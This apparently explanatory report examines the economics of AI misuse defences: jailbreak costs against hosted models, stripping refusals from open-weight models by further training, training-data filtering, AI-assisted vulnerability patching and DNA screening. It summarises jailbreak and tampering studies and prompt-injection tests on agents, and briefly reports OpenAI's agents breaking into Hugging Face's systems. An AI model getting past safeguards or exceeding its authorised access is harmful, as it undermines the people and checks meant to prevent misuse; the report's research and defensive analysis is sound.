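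At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the human researchers in its alignment experiment, that is an increase from $25 to about $1,050. The higher cost might deter a casual user, but a criminal group could easily pay it. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

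Progress has been uneven. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model was often much easier to break on other subjects than on biological weapons, and AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Biology gets the most attention, and fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones in biology than in hacking. So a company that can guard one field with low overhead may not be able to guard every field equally well for the same money.

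More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' GPQA scores with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands things that the weaker classifier guarding it does not. Developers may therefore have to upgrade their classifiers along with their models, which would limit how small and cheap a separate classifier can become.

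According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into its defences and on which models it protects. If so, the falling price of classifiers makes strong safeguards cheaper for companies that want them, but doesn't help the users of companies that don't. Even good safeguards on hosted models can only delay misuse, since open-weight models with similar abilities follow within months and are much harder to protect.

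### Tests in 2026

AISI found a universal jailbreak again in 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. These six hours and the seven that AISI needed in the biology test don't form a trend, because the tests cover different subjects and hacking has usually been less protected than biology.

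In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break. AISI's record suggests that someone with more time may still break a model that withstood one test, but the difference between the two pairs is large.

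Gemini 3.1 Pro got its result even though Google was already using probes on Gemini. The probes may not have failed, since they target hacking and the leaderboard also covers other fields. Still, a cheap and effective detector doesn't guarantee that the whole system is hard to break. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so models with weaker defences could improve without new research.

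Meanwhile, the capabilities that safeguards restrict keep getting cheaper to use. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong defences but no human defenders. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker using the hosted versions would also have to pay for a jailbreak.

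How much a jailbreak adds to the cost of an attack depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose it takes seven hours of work at $150 an hour, or $1,050. Using it for a single $168 attack makes the total cost about seven times as high. Over 100 attacks, it adds $10.50 to each. If the company blocks it after three attacks, it adds $350 to each, about twice the price of the attack itself.

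## Do safeguards last once a model's weights are published?

A company that hosts a model can block a jailbreak after three attacks, so the attacker has to find another. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can run the model on a rented computer, where the developer can't block anything. The attacker then only has to get past the safeguards once to use the model indefinitely.

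### What changes when anyone can download the model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Users who run the model themselves can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and no company sees their requests.

A developer also can't recall a flawed model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the existing copies would keep working.

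Refusals are easy to undo because of how developers add them. According to research reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), safety training often leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a "wrapper" that suppresses them.

Adding a safeguard and removing one both take little computing. Huang and colleagues, in the experiment on reasoning models described earlier, used at most two GPU-hours to train a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of hostile training, each adjusting the parameters once, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But the developer has to act first, and the safeguard has to withstand everyone who tries to remove it, because one person who succeeds can upload the altered model for others.

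If removing a safeguard costs $100 and 1,000 people use the altered copy, the cost is 10 cents per user. Making removal ten times as expensive raises this to $1, which would deter few people. To prevent misuse, removal has to cost more than anyone willing to share the altered copy would spend. Many people do share altered models. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been trained specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

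### How much recent open models refuse before anyone alters them

The cost of removing safeguards matters only if the model refuses harmful requests in the first place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and gave the model 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

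CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 10 longer tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and the model refused none. The tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and defenders do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. The model seems to have learned to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous work. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.

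The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 matches CAISI's results on longer tasks but not on 30 openly malicious requests, so it doesn't show that the model never refuses harmful requests.

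UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights. On the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

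The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Since it didn't refuse such work, an attacker doesn't have to remove any safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but those safeguards are on when customers use the models normally.

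Neither assessment measured the worst case, because the evaluators never tried to remove the models' trained refusals. CAISI describes its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound for this reason. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile training before release. Without such a test, a developer doesn't know what the model could do after hostile training.

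In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A delay like this helps to find faults that nobody could correct after release, and it gives software maintainers a little time to prepare. But any refusals Z.ai added in those two weeks are as easy to remove as the old ones, unless it also found a way to make them last.

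Some observers think the alarm is exaggerated. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would speed up attacks, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but it is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, a later model that its developer considered dangerous enough to delay.

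### What deliberate removal achieves

Removing refusals could also make a model less capable, and so less of a threat. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, some had ordinary safety training, and five had extra defences against tampering. The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways, making 40 attempts with each method to find the most effective settings. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

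Aiming only for the highest harmfulness score sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may produce convincing instructions that don't work.

Even among attempts that lowered the general score by no more than a tenth, every one of the 21 models could still reach a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Removing safeguards carelessly damages a model, but a patient person can avoid most of the damage by trying different settings and testing the results. If the altered model then circulates, other people can use it without repeating that work.

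In a smaller trial by Hossain and colleagues, a model's larger size didn't protect it from tampering. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. The researchers didn't test the best open models, which are much larger than either. The score measures how convincing an answer is, not whether its instructions would work, so 0.93 doesn't mean that the model could guide someone through making a weapon.

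### Training a model to resist tampering

Dozens of researchers have tried to make refusals permanent. One approach simulates attacks during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing after someone alters it. Another disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

Researchers who develop defences against tampering often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the choice of attack, because a defence can work well against the kind of tampering used in its training and fail against another.

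Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two with ordinary safety training, four of the methods left average harmfulness after tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, whose general score fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. Even then, tampering brought average harmfulness back to at least 0.70.

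The seventh method, TAR, shows the trade-off most clearly. A version its inventors had published lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop, and incorrect answers for the rest. A developer that wants people to use its model won't accept that loss for such a small gain.

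These defences did help against much weaker tampering, which used few training steps and a small share of harmful examples. Once tuned, a method called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still left a score of at least 0.82. Booster might therefore protect against accidents or half-hearted attempts. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training already has the computer, software and skill to run several thousand. The extra steps therefore add very little to the cost.

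### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They took a large collection of web text and filtered out biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. For safety, they used a harmless stand-in, the public test WMDP-Bio and related scientific papers.

Their filter is a cascade like those that protect hosted models. A program first searches each document for listed words such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to drop. This classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. At the same share, the classifier would cost $830,000 for a $100m training run.

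O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. On the hardest version of the biology test, which doesn't let the model compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the material they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Further training on encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those added defences.

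The costs were divided differently between developer and attacker than with refusal training. The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The attempt to undo it took 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the developer spent about $8,600 and the attacker about $100, but the attack didn't give the model the missing knowledge.

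An attacker could train for longer than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues tested, which they admit is not very many. They expect finding good training material to be harder. WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make, which suggests that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But here too, only one person has to bear the expense, because whoever assembles the material and restores the knowledge can share the resulting model. Nobody has yet measured how much material restoring the knowledge would take.

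Filtering training data also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from answering well as long as nobody tampered with them. No combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the missing information.

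It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues think a model adds little once a person has found the right paper. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model that understands the subject might also search better than one that doesn't. If so, filtering would still hinder a criminal whose model can search the web. Nobody has directly tested this on large models.

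### Does filtering become cheaper or better as models grow?

This filter would be easier to adopt by default than most safeguards. The computation it needs depends on how much text it reads, while the computation needed for training also depends on the size of the model. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, filtering would therefore take about 0.08% of the training computation instead of 0.83%. O'Brien and colleagues have also released their code, so other developers can start from a working filter.

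Filtering can also become more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, their method drops that sentence and keeps the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related field of biology.

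The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered model scored about as well as chance on two medical exams, lost a little ability in biology and lost none in other sciences.

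An attacker wouldn't need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the medical knowledge, because the filtered model already understands language. Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered model needed about 13 times as much further training to recover as a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training. Filtering held up better than erasure as models grew, but larger filtered models needed less further training to recover, as a share of their original training.

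Rathi and Radford's best method was to filter medical tokens out of the training data. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. They think it learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects. This contradicts an earlier worry that a model that had never seen dangerous material wouldn't know when to refuse. Filtering whole documents worked worse, since that model also refused many ordinary requests.

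None of these experiments used a model near the frontier. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs well before it could compete with other models of its size. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They can't say why, partly because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how. A larger model may also learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

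If a developer discovers a faulty filter only after the training run, the saving disappears. Correcting it could mean training the model again from the beginning. For the $100m model, the developer would have to either spend another $100m or publish a model that has learned material the filter should have removed.

Filtering works best on detailed knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, such as the biology in these tests. It doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests, because those tendencies don't depend on any particular set of facts. Hacking, where AISI found open-weight models only months behind the frontier, is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit attackers without harming defenders.

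Even if one developer filtered its training data perfectly, someone seeking help with a weapon could use another open-weight model trained on unfiltered data, including one that is already published.

### What published weights give to researchers and defenders

Published weights also make some safety work easier. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai because it could download the model. CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 covered only a selection of hacking evaluations because of how Moonshot was hosting the model at the time. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. The tampering experiments also needed models whose weights researchers could change. Some of the people who know most about removing safeguards are trying to build better ones, and they learned much of what they know on open models.

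This benefit is real, but it doesn't require publishing every model immediately. Much of the research above used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far from the most dangerous. Research on the strongest models is harder to do this way, but their developers could give access to selected researchers first. Casper and colleagues discuss such staged releases, including splitting a model so that the developer keeps part of it on its own servers. A split model runs more slowly because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

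Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is also a technology company with skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

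Companies are publishing safeguards too. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A business that runs an open-weight model can add such a classifier and get some of the protection of a hosted service, but criminals who run the same model won't install one.

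Some protections survive publication because users want to keep them. For example, an AI agent that reads someone's email may find a message with hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and the user has no reason to remove the agent's protection against this. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 in this way, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. When an automated system adapted the attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed ones. The developer's work on this protection can therefore benefit everyone who downloads the model.

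Users can still lose protections by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on harmless data, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its business, made models more willing to answer harmful requests with little loss of ability. Defences meant to resist tampering helped somewhat in that test. One of them, CRL, lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made no difference against deliberate attacks.

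## Do defences in the outside world get cheaper as fast as attacks?

A criminal who runs an altered open-weight model faces no classifier and no refusals. The damage then depends on outside defences, such as whether a hospital has updated its software or whether a DNA supplier screens its orders. These defences have to improve before dangerous abilities become common.

### The time to prepare

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments can't keep a given AI capability away from criminals for long, because it gets cheaper every year. She compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium to build. Inspectors could start by watching a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

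Toner would rather people used the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability spreads, to see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Safeguards on the leading models then only have to hold until the defences are ready.

For this to work, hosted safeguards have to hold throughout the buffer, and nobody can steal the model's weights. People also have to notice the danger early, since a warning that comes halfway through the buffer wastes half of it. An effective defence has to exist, and even organisations with little money have to be able to put it in place. The timing works if:

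warning time + buffer ≥ time defenders need

AISI's trends report put the general gap between closed and open models at 4 to 8 months, and its later hacking tests found a lag of 4 to 7 months. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, a US health research funding agency, says health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Most sectors could therefore finish patching in the 4 to 7 months before open models catch up. Health care, which needs about 16 months, would also need 9 to 12 months of warning time, the period between predicting a capability and seeing it appear at the frontier.

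An average patching time doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take. Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw at the start of a six-month buffer, a fix is ready the same day, and a constant share of the unpatched machines installs it each day. The share still vulnerable after 180 days is e^(−180/average), where the average is the mean number of days a machine takes to install the fix. That is 9% of machines if the average is 75 days and 69% if it is 491 days.

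Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the public release of the most capable models, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous abilities will come next. She doesn't promise that this will be enough, because someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that are out of control.

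Toner thinks having the better model can keep defenders safe in some cases, but only if they have built it into their products and working practices before attackers catch up. Software is a good place to test this idea because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as reveal passwords. After someone finds a possible vulnerability, an expert checks whether it is real and how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. They write, test and release a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw. Everyone who uses the program then has to install it.

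Researchers usually publish the details of a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much of this work a machine can do alone. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams ran automated systems on 54 million lines of real code into which the organisers had inserted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and patched 25%.

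DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, which could be a patch, proof that a flaw exists, or a correct assessment of a bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws patched. That overstates the cost of a patch because all the teams worked on the same problems. Even $8,300 is modest for a serious flaw, since companies pay outside researchers up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single report.

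The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Six were in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software, and 12 were in Java programs. The teams produced 11 patches for real flaws, all of them in Java. The contest showed that machines can patch many flaws cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so in old, complicated C code.

### What happened to the flaws Anthropic found

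In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

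Anthropic also scanned *open-source* projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Volunteers maintain many of them. The table combines figures from Anthropic's May report with figures from its dashboard in May and November. The May dashboard figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

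| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number left unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three a day. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and many were still within the 90-day window.

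The number of patches is also in dispute. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger probably undercounts, because Anthropic says that some maintainers release fixes without a public notice, and the ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes. That puts the share of reported flaws with a fix between 4% and 12%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the missing details and called the lack of patches "weird".

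Checking the candidates has been the bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and judged 94% of those valid. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Those maintainers have to do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

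Claude also overrates how serious findings are. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. A volunteer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

Writing the patch also takes time. In May, serious bugs in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to act. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*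 (2026).

### OpenAI's attempt to pay for the slow part

OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company's security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automated check had judged over 500,000 fixed. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't work out what share was fixed. A finding may also be far less serious than a critical flaw.

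One part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, pays security experts to check findings and help open-source maintainers fix them. To show why maintainers need help, OpenAI cites research finding that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten people had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that in the first week, engineers worked with 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs and 51 issues, 19 of which (37%) already had fixes. That share is well above Glasswing's 12%, but it covers one week and a small group of projects that had agreed to take part.

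The experts' time makes this approach expensive. By August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported over 400 vulnerabilities in the core (kernel) of a single operating system, which OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy makes it cheaper to find flaws and draft fixes, but small organisations still need staff who can test and install the fixes.

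### One flaw from start to finish

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known since 2024 about the problem underlying one PHP flaw but couldn't find a way to exploit or fix it. Researchers at the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and by 11 August one of them had shown that attackers could exploit the flaw. The fix came out on 21 October.

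Finding an exploitable flaw took 12 days, and preparing the fix took another 71. Those 71 days included time for making major changes to PHP itself and for warning hosting companies and governments so that they could prepare. Another security firm, Wiz, found the same flaws independently, so an attacker might have found them too. After details leaked on 20 October, the PHP developers released the fix a day earlier than planned.

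Attackers moved much faster. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that early attack code was circulating on the day of the release. According to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempted attacks in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

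Many administrators relied on Surý, a volunteer with another full-time job, who packages PHP so that they can install it easily. He warned afterwards that many sites hadn't updated. PHP 8.1 and older versions didn't get an official fix, although Surý says users can still patch them. Several European governments temporarily closed websites, mostly as a precaution, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). Losing a website for a day is also a cost of defence, and cheaper AI doesn't reduce it.

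OpenAI now proposes giving the organisations that protect others a head start on every flaw of this kind. The head start helps only while attackers lack similar tools. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) points out that defenders may run short of time to prepare if widely available models are close behind the ones that find the flaws.

### Why installing a patch is still slow

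A patch costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to install it on every affected machine. In November 2026 Calif published a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. It affects the software that runs Java programs, so administrators have to replace every copy of that software, including those inside *containers*, packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run. According to Hackaday, tools that check a program's components for known flaws won't detect this one, so administrators first have to find the copies.

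Some equipment can't be fixed. In the same month, SonicWall urged customers to immediately replace an old generation of its firewalls, devices that control what enters a network. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) also reports that Google discovered an operation that turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human involvement. Each patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so organisations that update slowly become easier to attack when the patch comes out.

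They have good reasons to be slow. In April 2026 a Microsoft security update left some Windows servers restarting repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). A hospital that installs every patch immediately might stop an attacker but shut down its own records system. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers get protection sooner but have to do the testing themselves. OpenAI has suggested that automated systems could one day scan the whole internet and patch the flaws they find. This would make installation much cheaper, but a bad patch could then break thousands of organisations' systems at once.

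Even a small organisation can avoid a lot of risk by first fixing the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 (0.2%) were on the US government's list of such flaws. But the list can't include flaws whose use nobody has noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

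### Does extra computing power favour the attacker?

Defenders increasingly use language models, so it matters whether those models can resist attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) compared models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. Larger models weren't consistently harder to trick unless they had also been trained on examples of attacks. This training helped, but attackers succeeded more often as they used more computing. Across all the models tested, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did, though Howe and colleagues thought that much larger models might eventually reverse this.

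Those models are now old, and the trend doesn't settle what happens with today's. AISI has also found that more capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a newer experiment, Help Net Security reports, researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities retrained AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. The agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests. A company that gives an AI agent control over its patches therefore has to defend the agent as well.

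### Biology needs goods and institutions

A software patch can reach the whole world in minutes, but a vaccine has to be made in a factory and given to each person. Toner's list of defences against biological threats is mostly physical and includes stockpiles of protective equipment, systems to detect outbreaks, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production.

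AI already helps with the written planning an attacker would need. AISI found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus than people who used only the internet. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models trail frontier models by four to eight months in biology too, that buffer has probably ended.

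DNA synthesis screening is the defence most like software. Companies make DNA to order, and a screening program compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, an expert reviews the order and the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen, and the consortium has said that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The rest is outside the agreement, and an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't screen.

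Non-profit organisations offer free screening software, so the computing cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The cost of having experts check the alarms is harder to reduce. Suppose 1% of DNA orders raise an alarm, and each alarm takes an expert an hour to check, at $100 an hour. That adds $1 to the average order, or 1% of a $100 order. If DNA becomes ten times cheaper and the expert's pay stays the same, screening adds 10%. A company that competes on price then has more reason to skip screening, unless the law requires it.

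### Which parts of a defence can get cheap

The table splits each defence into the part people can copy and the part someone has to do or buy in each place.

| Defence | What copies freely | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Models and scanning tools | Experts who check the results |
| Fixing shared software | The patch | Testing and installing it on each system |
| Replacing old equipment | Almost nothing | Buying and fitting new devices |
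| DNA screening | The matching software and its database | Expert review, and persuading every seller to join |
| Detecting outbreaks | Software that analyses the data | Collecting and testing samples |
| Vaccines and protective equipment | The design | Trials, factories and delivery |

A defence always costs at least as much as the steps that AI doesn't make cheaper. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year protecting its software, with $40,000 going to finding flaws and writing fixes and $60,000 to testing and installing them. If AI makes finding flaws and writing fixes ten times cheaper each year, that work costs $400 after two years, but the total only falls to $60,400. Over the same period, an attack that consists entirely of computing becomes 100 times cheaper.

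Few attacks consist entirely of computing. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money, and someone who wants to make a pathogen has to do the laboratory work. These steps are also hard to automate, so the whole attack gets cheaper more slowly than a model's answers do. Hacking has fewer such steps than biology, and defenders are slowest at installing patches, which they do when attackers can already study the fix.

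## Do developers adopt cheap safeguards without being made to?

Many organisations are slow to install security patches, although a patch costs almost nothing to copy. AI developers and the businesses that build on their models face a similar choice about safety tools, many of which are now free. If few of them use the tools, the low price does little to reduce risk.

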